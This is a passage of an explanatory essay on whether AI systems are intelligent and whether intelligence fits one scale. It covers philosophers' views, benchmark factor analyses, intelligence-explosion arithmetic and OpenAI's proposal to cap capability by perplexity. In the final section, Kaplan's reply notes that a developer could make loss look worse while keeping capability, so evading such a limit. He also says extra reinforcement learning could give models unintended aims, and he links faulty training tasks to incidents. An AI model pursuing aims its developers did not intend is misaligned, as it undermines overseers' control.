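| Acts like us | Another person | Block's Martians and his lookup machine |
| Acts differently | A completely paralysed person | The chess engine Stockfish |

Defining intelligence by the Turing test requires a system to be in the top row, while the three-step argument requires it to be in the left-hand column. Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, which requires neither. They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", unfamiliar in both ways, and compare this with flight, which evolved separately in different groups of animals, whose wings differ and suit different conditions. A system that uses a very different method should also fail in different places, so a bizarre mistake reveals a blind spot but doesn't by itself prove a lack of intelligence. People have blind spots too, such as optical illusions,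 which might look ridiculous to a creature that didn't share them.

Philosophers of mind have a more general reason to doubt that intelligence requires a mechanism like ours. In the 1960s Hilary Putnam argued that mental states are *multiply realisable*, meaning that different physical systems can have the same ones. An octopus can presumably feel pain although its nervous system is very unlike a human being's, so pain can't be one kind of human brain state. This argument helped to popularise *functionalism*, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. Pain, for example, is whatever state results from injury and makes an animal want to get away. On this view, being made of silicon doesn't prevent a system from having a mind.

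Multiple realisation allows for a mind in a computer, but it does not show that any existing program has one. Nor does it make internal organisation irrelevant. Functionalists still care how a system is organised inside, because a causal role includes effects on other inner states, and Block's machine has hardly any inner states apart from its place in the table. Multiple realisation does bear on what to put into a definition. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) point out in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* that if someone defines an ability partly by its physical implementation, it becomes logically impossible for a computer to have that ability, and no experiment could show otherwise.

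### Engines and dishwashers

Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence purely by what a system achieves. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they compare a rocket engine, a combustion engine and a hamster wheel, which have almost nothing in common inside but all produce motion. The stock market, Stockfish and a human brain are just as different from one another, and each does some predicting or steering. Yudkowsky and Soares don't insist on their definition in other contexts ("Words are just words"), but they ask readers of their book not to think of AI as artificial consciousness or "human-ishness".

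The comparison shows that one can define an achievement clearly and reason about it without knowing the mechanism behind it, which is all that Yudkowsky and Soares need. It can't prove that "intelligence" is like "engine" rather than "handwritten". But predicting when an engine will fail requires looking inside. A flock of birds can stop a jet engine and a flat battery can stop an electric motor, even if both were producing the same power a minute earlier.

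The philosopher Luciano Floridi uses a similar comparison to argue against calling AI intelligent. He told Schismenos and Perperidis (2025) that either he or a dishwasher can wash the dishes, and that a visitor who sees only clean dishes can't tell which did it. So the result doesn't show what process produced it. Yudkowsky and Soares could agree with all of this, because they use "intelligence" for achieving the result, while Floridi reserves it for one way of achieving it.

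Floridi (2023), in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, argues that AI has separated successful action from any need for intelligence or understanding. He counts a language model as a new kind of agent because, unlike a sea wave, which also affects the world, it can learn to act better. In his view, it lacks meaning. He agrees with the philosopher John Searle, who imagined sitting in a room and following a rule book to answer Chinese messages. Searle would only be matching shapes, but people outside might think he understood Chinese. Floridi compares this to a machine assembling a million-piece jigsaw of Raphael's *School of Athens* on a transparent screen. The machine works from behind, where the pieces are blank, and only tests which shapes fit together. A person on the other side sees the picture emerge and assumes that the machine sees it too.

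The illustration makes the machine's job look more mechanical than it is. A jigsaw's manufacturer fixes the solution by cutting the pieces, so anyone who matches the shapes will get the picture, but nobody has prepared the answer to a new question in advance. The illustration also wrongly implies that nothing inside the machine corresponds to the picture. Claude had features for pre-eclampsia, and the small Othello network represented the state of the board.

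Floridi can reply that these are only more patterns among symbols, and that having a feature for an illness isn't the same as understanding what it is to be ill. This is hard to refute, but it's unclear what could count against his view. Some of his evidence in 2023 was easier to test, such as ChatGPT's failure to work out that the only daughter of Laura's mother must be Laura. He noted then that such mistakes tend not to last, and if his claim is about meaning, correcting them wouldn't affect it.

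### Doubts about the concept

The philosopher of mind Tim Crane rejects the first premise. In *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, an interview with Arnold (2026), he says that "intelligent" is an evaluative word like "moral" or "rational". People are thinking whether they do it intelligently or unintelligently, and which it is depends on the context. Someone who is poor at logic may have a sharp sense of how other people feel, and this ability shares no hidden nature with skill at mathematics. On this view, researchers who hope to discover what intelligence is in general and program it into a computer are looking for something that doesn't exist. Crane also denies that people, machines and animals have places on a single scale.

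Crane thinks that good performance is not enough to make a machine intelligent, because AI systems have no minds and so there is no thinking to evaluate. He argues that a mind needs a single point of view. A chatbot answers hundreds of thousands of people at once, and if one person gave all those answers, we would suspect some sort of breakdown.

This argument treats the model as one thing, but each conversation is a separate run of the network with its own context. Crane's point counts against a single mind spread over all the conversations, but it doesn't exclude a point of view within each. Whether there is one seems to have more to do with consciousness than with intelligence, since a program with no point of view could still win at chess or find a flaw in a proof.

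Bender doubts the concept for a different reason, arguing that intelligence is ill defined even in people because the idea goes back to race science and to the belief that one number can represent a person's mental abilities. Comparing machines with people doesn't produce a clear definition either. A system might count as AI if it can do something that only people could do before, or only if it can do everything people can do, and it isn't obvious what "everything" includes. These are reasons to avoid the word for machines, but they apply to people too, so they don't depend on a difference in mechanism. Bender's claim that only people attach meaning to words does depend on one, and on that point Bender is close to Floridi.

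### Agüera y Arcas and Hinton

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, accepts that intelligence is a process and says that machines have it. "Few mainstream authors claim that AI is 'real' intelligence," he writes in his 2025 book *What Is Intelligence?*, in a passage that Open Forum's *Is AI intelligent?* quotes. "I do." In outline, his argument is this:

1. Anything that copies itself in a changing environment benefits from predicting that environment, especially if it has other living things around it.
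2. Prediction is a computation, and a computation is the same whatever physical material carries it out.
3. Brains mostly predict, and so do language models.
4. So both have intelligence in the same sense.

He means the second step literally. Harvard Gazette's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (2025) quotes him as saying that brains "are computers", not just like computers. According to Poggio Lab, he thinks intelligence is continuous from the first self-replicating molecules to modern AI.

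If he is right, the second premise of the three-step argument is false, because learned systems do have the process. But his claim relies on a very broad description of that process. He told Cashin-Garbutt (2025), in *Could computation connect the origins of life and intelligence?*, that he wasn't sure life and intelligence were different things. If "intelligent" is used broadly enough to cover bacteria, calling a language model intelligent tells us very little about what it can do. Two systems can also both make predictions but have little else in common.

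The traditional objection, which Open Forum also describes, is that intelligence develops through a living creature's sensory contact with the physical world. Agüera y Arcas answers that computation underlies intelligence in all living things. Even if that is true, an animal may starve if it predicts badly, whereas a language model only gets a higher loss during training. A description of the computation alone leaves out this difference, which some people may think matters.

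Geoffrey Hinton makes the more specific claim that language models understand the text they process. He often refers to a small network he trained in the 1980s on two family trees, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each. The network had to complete statements such as "Colin's mother is Victoria". It learned from 100 of the 104 facts, and usually got the other four right. Some of its units had come to represent generations and branches of a family, although nobody had programmed them in, and the network combined these features to find the answer. Hinton thinks that large models do the same with vastly more features, and that people understand sentences in much the same way. He does not think that predicting the next word rules out understanding, because in his view a model has to understand a question to predict a good answer.

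Hinton names a process that people and models might share, and the features researchers have since found in large models fit his description. His claim is less well supported for people, because neuroscientists haven't established that human understanding works this way. Floridi would say that a network can infer who Colin's mother is without having any idea what a mother is.

### The *Nature* comment

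In February 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, published a comment in *Nature* arguing that current language models already have general intelligence. They informally define a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. In the University of California's account of the comment, Johnson explains that they look for breadth across areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and for depth within each. They don't require a system to be perfect, to master every task, to work as people do or to outperform them.

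Chen and his colleagues sort the evidence into three levels. The first is ordinary conversation, and a study in March 2025 found that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they picked the actual people. The second is expert work, such as winning gold medals at olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary discovery, which very few people achieve. Chen's group judged that models had reached the first two levels. Since then, AI systems have solved the unit distance problem and refuted the 3SUM hypothesis, so the third no longer looks far off, at least in mathematics.

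People credit one another with intelligence because of what they say and do, without looking inside anyone's head, and Chen and his colleagues want to apply the same standard to machines. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a summary on a philosophy news site, drew a sharp reply from the philosopher Tim Maudlin. People do know, he wrote, that other people's heads contain a human brain like their own. He compares this to buying fruit. A shopper can usually recognise real fruit at a glance, but not if a lot of people have been making convincing imitations. Engineers have built language models to produce humanlike text, and taking that into account isn't bias.

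Maudlin is right that a mechanism can be evidence even if it is not part of the definition. A good exam result is weaker evidence of intelligence in a model than in a student, because the exam may have been in the model's training data. But further evidence can make up for this. The shopper can cut the fruit open, and researchers can set unpublished problems or trace how the model reaches its answers. Maudlin told another reader that no performance could be good enough, because Block's table could produce it. That seems too strict for real machines. Block's table would be too large to exist, so a machine that solves enough new problems must be doing something other than looking up answers. Maudlin replies that language models show how compact an unintelligent system can be, but this assumes that they are unintelligent.

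In *AI and the human mind*, a letter also published in *Nature*, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) argues that only the human mind is a black box. He says engineers know that language models work by "statistical optimization of token prediction", which explains their behaviour without any need for intelligence. But this describes how a model acquired its weights. It doesn't explain what the weights do, such as Claude's unusual way of adding. Bergen, who co-wrote the comment, says that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building these systems.

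Vannacci would accept that a machine had general intelligence only if its known mechanism couldn't fully account for its behaviour. People would fail the same test if neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely. He could exempt people on the ground that the concept of intelligence comes from them, but that reason doesn't depend on what anyone knows about mechanisms.

Chen and his colleagues are less convincing about bodies and goals. They call it anthropocentric to require a body, citing the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and an imaginary alien that talks to us by radio. In the discussion at Daily Nous, Daniel Story objected that their own definition is anthropocentric, since it refers to the tasks that humans can do, and that some of these tasks involve moving around. Will Conner pointed out that Hawking had a body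 and pursued his own goals. Chen and his colleagues answer the objection that models don't set their own goals by saying that the Oracle of Delphi also spoke only when asked a question. That is a fair point about intelligence in some sense, but Conner was writing about *general* intelligence, which he thinks may require forming new goals in new situations. *Turing cycles* (2026) makes a related criticism, that Chen and his colleagues' comment slips from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", a term that already has several meanings.

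### Double standards

Critics often cite the false statements that models make with great confidence. Chen and his colleagues answer that people have false memories and biases too, and nobody concludes that they lack intelligence. The philosopher Cameron Buckner named this kind of unfairness *anthropofabulation*, which means judging animals or machines against an inflated picture of what people can do. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives the example of grammar tests, where researchers may expect a network to be almost perfect but ignore people's mistakes. People also make mistakes on BLiMP, which is one of these tests.

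A student may fail an exam on material she knows because she is nervous, or pass one on material she doesn't know by cheating. Psychologists therefore distinguish *competence*, what someone can do under ideal conditions, from *performance*, what they do on a particular occasion. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers apply this distinction to both the successes and the failures of people, but only to the successes of models. On their account, researchers doubt that a model has an ability when it succeeds, but conclude that it lacks the ability when it fails.

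Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models on sentences with several nested clauses, in which a verb has to agree with a noun much earlier on. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had received none. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the models' prompts, they did as well as people or better, even on more deeply nested sentences. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank asked models which of two sentences was better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". The models often did worse at this than when the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave the two sentences. A model can evidently be sensitive to grammar and still be bad at answering questions about it.

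Other cases are harder to judge. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell gave models puzzles such as "If ABC changes to ABE, what does MNO change to?" The answer is MNQ, because the last letter moves two places along. Models did worse when the researchers rearranged the alphabet, and Lewis and Mitchell inferred that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues argued that the models failed because they were bad at counting without extra software, and the solver has to count along the new alphabet. This may be right, but people have to keep track of positions too, and if a critic of double standards can always find such an excuse, no failure will count against a model. Millière and Rathkopf recommend looking inside the model to check what caused the failure.

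They also object to what they call *mechanistic chauvinism*, the assumption that if a model solves a problem differently from people, its ability can't be genuine, however well it does. They say a model that has memorised a long list of sums isn't competent at addition, because it will fail on sums outside the list, but a model that has learned a general method is competent, even if no human adds that way. Block would give the same verdict on both. Here the mechanism matters because it affects what the system will do in cases that nobody has tried, and an unfamiliar method may be more or less reliable than the human one.

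The primatologist Frans de Waal coined the word *anthropodenial* for refusing to see humanlike abilities in animals that have them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as the opposite error to anthropomorphism, and people can make either error about a machine. But a harsh test is not always anthropodenial. A scientist testing whether a model has an ability should give it clear instructions and enough time, but a hospital deciding whether it can depend on the model has to count every failure, including those caused by badly worded questions, because its staff will sometimes write them.

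## Whether intelligence can be measured on one scale

People who compare AI systems usually combine the results of individual tests into rankings. Many also picture a single line from insects through chimpanzees and people up to superintelligence, meaning a system that greatly exceeds people in virtually all cognitive domains of interest. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that nobody can draw such a line without arbitrary choices. Psychologists have argued for over a century about whether one number can represent a person's mental abilities, and researchers now apply psychologists' methods to language models.

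### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test usually did well on quite different ones. Later researchers found the same in many countries and with many sets of tests. They call this pattern, in which scores on different tests all correlate positively, the *positive manifold*.

A correlation is a number from −1 to 1. It is 1 if the scores on two tests rise together in a straight line, 0 if they have no such relation, and −1 if one falls in a straight line as the other rises. The verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, correlate at 0.72, according to the blogger Scott Alexander's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023).

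To summarise many tests in one number, researchers often use *principal component analysis*:

1. They rescale each test so that its scores have an average of 0 and a variance, a measure of spread, of 1. The total variance then equals the number of tests.
2. They look for the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from one test-taker to the next. (The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise one could increase the variance without limit by choosing larger weights.) This sum is the first principal component.
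3. They divide its variance by the number of tests, which gives the share of all the variation that it accounts for.
4. They look for further sums that are uncorrelated with the ones they already have.

For the SAT, let *m* and *v* be a student's mathematics and verbal scores, each rescaled to have variance 1. The correlation between them is 0.72, so the first principal component, (*m* + *v*)/√2, has variance 1 + 0.72 = 1.72, which is 86 per cent of the total of 2. The second component, (*m* − *v*)/√2, accounts for the other 14 per cent and shows whether a student is better at mathematics or at words.

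A share like this is hard to interpret without knowing the number of tests. If the two parts of the SAT were unrelated, the first component would still account for 50 per cent. With five unrelated tests it would account for 20 per cent, and with five tests that all correlate at 0.5 it would account for (1 + 4 × 0.5)/5 = 60 per cent.

When the first component is much larger than the rest, researchers often treat it as a *general factor*, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores. In people, it typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). It also predicts how well people do in education and at work. General factors from independently assembled sets of tests correlate with one another at more than 0.95.

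The general factor is a useful summary, but psychologists disagree about whether it corresponds to anything in the mind. Spearman thought of it as a kind of mental energy. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson pointed out that tests can correlate without any such common cause. Suppose that the mind has 100 small, independent skills, all equally important, and that every test draws on 60 of them at random. Any two tests will share about 36 skills, so their scores will correlate at about 36/60 = 0.6. The results will show a strong general factor, even though no general ability produced it.

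### The comparison with strength

Alexander argues that people can talk sensibly about intelligence without believing in a hidden essence. He sees concepts as bundles of useful correlations. Saying that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother means that he could lift more, grip harder and beat her at wrestling. These claims are nearly always true or false together, so using one word for them saves time. But it is unclear who is stronger if Tyson boxes better than Arnold Schwarzenegger and Schwarzenegger lifts more. If arm strength turned out to be unrelated to grip or to winning fights, people would have good reason to stop using the word "strong".

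Alexander thinks intelligence works the same way. Einstein was more intelligent than a toddler because he was better at arithmetic, riddles and reading, but there may be no answer to whether he was more intelligent than Beethoven. The SAT's correlation of 0.72 is close to the 0.76 between the grip strength of people's two hands. Alexander mentions that Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, scored 135 on an IQ test. That is low for the best player in the world, but high for someone who stood out only at chess.

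Alexander extends this to animals and machines. People would beat chimpanzees and cows on both parts of the SAT, and GPT-4 beats GPT-2 on both. He explains this with what the computer scientist Richard Sutton calls the *bitter lesson*, which is that adding computing power and data to a general learning method works better than programming in expert knowledge. As a network gets bigger and learns from more data, it tends to improve at many things at once.

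However, two abilities that go together in one population may not go together in another. People with a strong grip can usually lift heavy boxes, but a forklift can lift far more than any person and can't grip a doorknob. Someone who can multiply ten-digit numbers mentally is probably good at other kinds of mathematics, but a pocket calculator that can multiply them isn't. The correlations between human abilities therefore don't show that a model with excellent exam results will be good at anything else. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make this point about IQ tests, on which some language models do better than the average person. They say that doing well on such puzzles goes along with a broader ability, at best, "in one species".

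### Whether the weights matter

Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to measuring intelligence on a single scale at all. They imagine dividing all cognitive tasks into types, deciding how much each type should count, and combining a system's results into one score. One scheme might give a score of 3.56, but another equally plausible scheme would give a very different number. Someone would have to decide, for instance, whether to count vision or five-finger grasping, both of which take complex processing. Some fish can detect electrical fields in water and human beings can't, so a list of tasks that leaves out this ability already favours human beings. The same objection applies to the weights in Legg and Hutter's formula.

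The weights don't always affect the ranking, though. Suppose system A scores 90 in mathematics and 80 in planning, B scores 60 and 50, and C scores 50 and 95. A ranks above B whatever the weights, because it is better at both. But A ranks above C if the two scores count equally, and below C if planning counts for 80 per cent of the total.

Einstein is better than a toddler at everything on the list, while Einstein and Beethoven are each better at some things. Alexander doesn't claim that everyone has an exact place on the line, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel don't deny that one system can be better than another at everything on a list. They disagree mainly about how often two profiles cross, with each ahead on some abilities. Chilson and Schwitzgebel concede that a single scale loses a great deal of information only "to the extent correlations among different dimensions are weak", and the strength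 of those correlations can be measured.

The definition of superintelligence does not require weights either. A system that greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains of interest will score higher than people under any reasonable weighting of those domains. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent can be at least as good as every other in all computable environments, but their proof covers strange environments that nobody will ever encounter. The definition still requires someone to list the domains of interest. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think a system that greatly exceeds people in virtually all of them is much less likely than one that is superhuman at many things while people keep an advantage at others.

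### Correlations among models

Krakauer tested how strongly abilities correlate in language models by treating each model as a test-taker and each *benchmark* (a standard set of questions or tasks) as a test. He collected results for 39 models from 2019 to 2025 and had scores for 19 of them on all five benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. The first component accounted for 90 per cent of the variance, far more than it does in people.

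Krakauer also cites an earlier study by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, who tested 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found a general factor that accounted for about 66 per cent of the variance in scores. They suggested calling this factor achievement rather than intelligence. In their view, it resembles what psychologists call crystallised intelligence, which is accumulated knowledge and skill, and there was little evidence of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason flexibly about new problems. This is close to Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence, so a strong general factor doesn't show whether the benchmarks measure skill or intelligence.

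Percentages like these are hard to compare with human ones, because newer models are better at nearly everything. Suppose that two old models score (20, 30) and (30, 20) on two benchmarks, and two new ones score (70, 80) and (80, 70). Within each generation, the model that is better on one benchmark is worse on the other, so the correlation is −1. Across all four models, however, the average on each benchmark is 50. The old models' distances from it are (−30, −20) and (−20, −30), and the new models' are (20, 30) and (30, 20). The correlation is the sum of the products of these distances, divided by the sum of their squares on either benchmark:

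(600 + 600 + 600 + 600) / (900 + 400 + 400 + 900) = 2,400 / 2,600 ≈ 0.92

In either generation, a developer seems to gain one ability at the expense of the other, but someone who saw only the figure of 0.92 would think the two go together. A sample that mixed toddlers with adults would mislead in the same way.

Krakauer dealt with this by subtracting each benchmark's upward trend over time from the models' scores. The remainder showed how much better or worse a model was than expected for its release date. All the correlations were still positive, and the first component accounted for 77 per cent of the variance. So, unlike the four models in the example, a real model that is unusually good at programming for its age is usually also unusually good at science.

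The factor may be getting weaker. On a set of four benchmarks, it accounted for 92 per cent of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80 per cent among seven from the following six months, and 64 per cent among four released after that. Krakauer says that four models are too few to support statistical conclusions. The drop from 92 to 80 is better supported, and adding a fifth benchmark makes it 92 to 77. Krakauer attributes the decline to specialisation, as developers went from simply building larger networks to training models for extended reasoning, tools or code. Some of the decline could also come from the benchmarks, because as the best models approach full marks, the differences between them become small and depend more on chance.

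Krakauer's claim that there are trade-offs beneath the general factor is weaker. After he removed the first component, seven of the ten correlations among the five benchmarks were negative, and the average was −0.24. He infers that models gain in some areas at the expense of others. But removing the first component would make most of these correlations negative anyway. The five benchmarks had almost equal weights in it, so each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero, and a model above zero on one benchmark must be below zero on others. For five benchmarks with equal variance, this alone gives an average correlation of −1/4, almost exactly what he found. The individual pairs are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated positively with advanced science, and school arithmetic with programming.

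### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI publishes a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI applied principal component analysis to the benchmark scores to see how much a single score leaves out. The first component accounted for about half of the variance, and the benchmarks that contributed most to it all had positive weights. That share is lower than Krakauer's 90 per cent, which is unsurprising because Epoch AI used newer and more varied benchmarks. A second component was barely distinguishable from chance. Models that scored high on it were good at operating a computer or doing office tasks, but relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI named this component "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all Claude models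 from Anthropic, while GPT-5 was among the five lowest.

The group considers two explanations for the general component. One underlying ability may govern a model's performance on apparently unrelated tasks, so that a developer who improves it improves everything. Or models may have many separate abilities, which developers improve together because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way, just as Spearman's mental energy and Thomson's overlapping skills would produce similar test results. The Claudiness component is slight evidence for separate abilities, because Anthropic had concentrated on agents that write code, and this didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

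A test of something no developer had trained for could tell the two explanations apart. If the generally better models also did better on it, they would probably share a broad ability. Such a test is hard to find, because outsiders don't know what was in the training data. Epoch AI found that benchmarks in different fields agree on model rankings almost as well as benchmarks in the same field, with median correlations of 0.68 and 0.79. This favours a broad ability, but Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering models from many years will agree more for that reason alone.

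These studies compare models with one another and do not place people on the same scale. In 2026, researchers tried to add people to the index. Most people find abstract visual puzzles easy and do no better than chance on advanced science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern, so no single ranking can be right for both kinds of task. The researchers therefore used four axes: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long practical tasks, and older kinds of question answering. They estimated in August 2026 that the best models were ahead of every group of people on science, about level with skilled generalists on practical tasks, and between average people and experts on puzzles.

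The details are uncertain because the researchers had results for only about 6 per cent of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark, and had to make assumptions to get a single set of axes. They also warn that the science questions mainly test broad recall. A chemist who can't answer a question about genetics may still be a much better scientist than a model that can answer questions in both fields. But the basic difficulty doesn't depend on the calculations. A person and a model are often like A and C in the earlier example, so which one ranks higher depends on the choice of weights.

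### The uneven profile

People who follow AI often call its abilities "jagged". Such an *uneven profile* is a mix of superhuman and subhuman abilities unlike any typical person's. AI systems have solved the unit distance problem and refuted the 3SUM hypothesis, both of which specialists had been unable to settle for decades. Someone who knew only this might expect them to do ordinary research work at least as well as a capable employee.

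Two AI models with roughly the same score on a single index can differ greatly in how useful they are. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, November 2026) reports how six recent models performed on tasks from Epoch's own work, which Epoch graded by hand. None of the models reached the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. They reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. The two leading models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, have roughly the same score on Epoch's index, but on these tasks Astra averaged 65 per cent of the expected standard, 17 points behind Fable.

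The standard was demanding, and most people would presumably fail it too. Epoch AI hires for these skills, and its graders have definite preferences. Two of the Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Even so, a human mathematician who had solved an Erdős problem would probably know which result in a report matters most without being told. One possible reason for the gap is that a computer program can check a proof or code, so developers can automatically reward a model for getting it right. Nobody has an equally reliable way to score judgement about what is worth reporting.

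Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that an AI can make a bizarre mistake and still be intelligent, and that it can have one brilliant success without having a humanlike range of abilities. They cite the philosopher Susan Schneider, who uses the term "savant systems" for AI that far surpasses people at some things and falls short at others. Schneider warns that people who expect AI to act just like a person before it becomes superintelligent may be caught off guard.

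A model with uneven abilities can still come to outperform people on every task. Suppose that people score 50 on each of four tasks, and a model scores 95, 80, 40 and 30. If each of the model's scores rises by 25, up to a maximum of 100, its scores are still uneven, but it is ahead on every task. How long people keep an advantage therefore depends on how fast the model's weakest abilities improve, which may be hard to predict from its strongest ones.

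### Whether an intelligence explosion needs a scale

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of these activities, it could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good predicted that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion" and called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make."

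Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that people often picture the growth of intelligence as a curve, with time on one axis and intelligence on the other. If intelligence can't be ordered linearly, there is nothing to put on the vertical axis, and intelligence can't be what grows exponentially.

Even if AI models could be ranked by intelligence, the ranking wouldn't be enough to show that intelligence is accelerating. That also requires knowing which differences in intelligence count as equal. Suppose that four models, released a year apart, can complete tasks that take a person one, two, four and eight hours. Progress is speeding up if it is measured in hours, because the yearly gains are 1, 2 and 4, but it is steady if it is measured in doublings, because there is one each year. Both scales put the models in the same order.

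Epoch AI has had to choose how to scale its measures of AI progress. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index rose almost twice as fast in the most recent two years as in the two years before, with the change in April 2024. Its *Have AI capabilities accelerated* uses the index and several other measures, and takes the logarithm of one of them, the length of tasks that models can complete, to make progress roughly linear. Using the logarithm is reasonable, and a faster rise on the same scale is still evidence that something changed, but it doesn't show that models gained twice as much intelligence per year.

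Good's argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't require intelligence to be measurable on one scale. Alexander compares it to a box of steroids with a very tight lid. Anyone strong enough to open the box can take the steroids and become stronger. This "strength explosion" makes sense even if nobody can say whether Tyson or Schwarzenegger is stronger. Alexander adds that people have already made themselves more capable in a similar way, by inventing writing and treating iodine deficiency. He claims only that an intelligence explosion is a coherent idea, and leaves open whether one will happen.

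One can describe the process in terms of research speed instead. Suppose that AI systems do AI research, and that it takes them 12 months to develop successors that work twice as fast. If the next doubling is equally difficult, the successors need 6 months, the generation after that needs 3, and so on. The total time can never exceed

12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 24 months

so research speed would rise without limit within two years, until something such as a shortage of chips stopped it. If each doubling were instead three times as difficult as the one before, the times would be 12, 18, 27 months and so on, and progress would slow down. The disagreement is then about how quickly research gets harder, and neither side has to measure intelligence.

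A single scale does matter for what happens next. Good's machine surpasses people at *every* intellectual activity, but the process just described only makes systems better at AI research. If one underlying ability governs how well a model does at everything, systems that become much better at AI research will also become better at persuasion, strategy and biology. If the abilities are separate, people or AI systems will have to improve each one, although a very fast AI researcher might do that quickly too. Benchmark results don't yet show which is true.

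### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a practical use for a single scale. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that AI companies use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company, called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold.

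Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose that a model gives the next three words of a text, as they actually occur, the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Its losses, −ln *p*, are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. The average, 1.39, is the *log-perplexity*, and the perplexity is *e* to that power:

*e*^1.39 ≈ 4

On average, the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that correctly predicted every word with certainty would have a perplexity of 1.

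According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between about 0.70 and 0.68. Pachocki argues that the other techniques in modern AI mostly "harness" the intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. If so, there is one underlying ability, which perplexity measures.

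Perplexity has advantages over an index of benchmarks. Nobody has to choose how much weight to give mathematics relative to law, and a model can't get full marks and make the scale useless, as happens with exams. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), points out that different models' scores are hard to compare, partly because developers cut text into fragments in different ways. If a model has a total loss of 12 on a sentence, its average loss is 1 if the software cuts the sentence into 12 fragments and 1.2 if it cuts it into 10. Dividing by the number of characters instead corrects for this, but the choice of text still matters. Mowshowitz also quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity. So even if perplexity ranks models correctly, a regulator couldn't use it to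 predict what a model would be able to do.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and called loss "an excellent research tool", but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

His main objection is that loss measures only pretraining, not the reinforcement learning that follows. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. It also reports that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, another reasoning model, but scored 137 against o3's 149. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*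 (2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning.

Kaplan also thinks that companies could easily evade a limit by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. Ivanov gives an extreme example in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. A model that never produces the letter Z gives it a probability of zero. Since −ln *p* grows without bound as *p* approaches zero, the model's perplexity is infinite on any text containing a Z, however capable it is otherwise.

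The third drawback is that companies would probably respond to a limit on pretraining by doing more reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this stage is more likely to give a model aims that its developers didn't intend. Anthropic uses thousands of simulated tasks in this training, and 凤凰网科技 reports that the company has evidence that faulty tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

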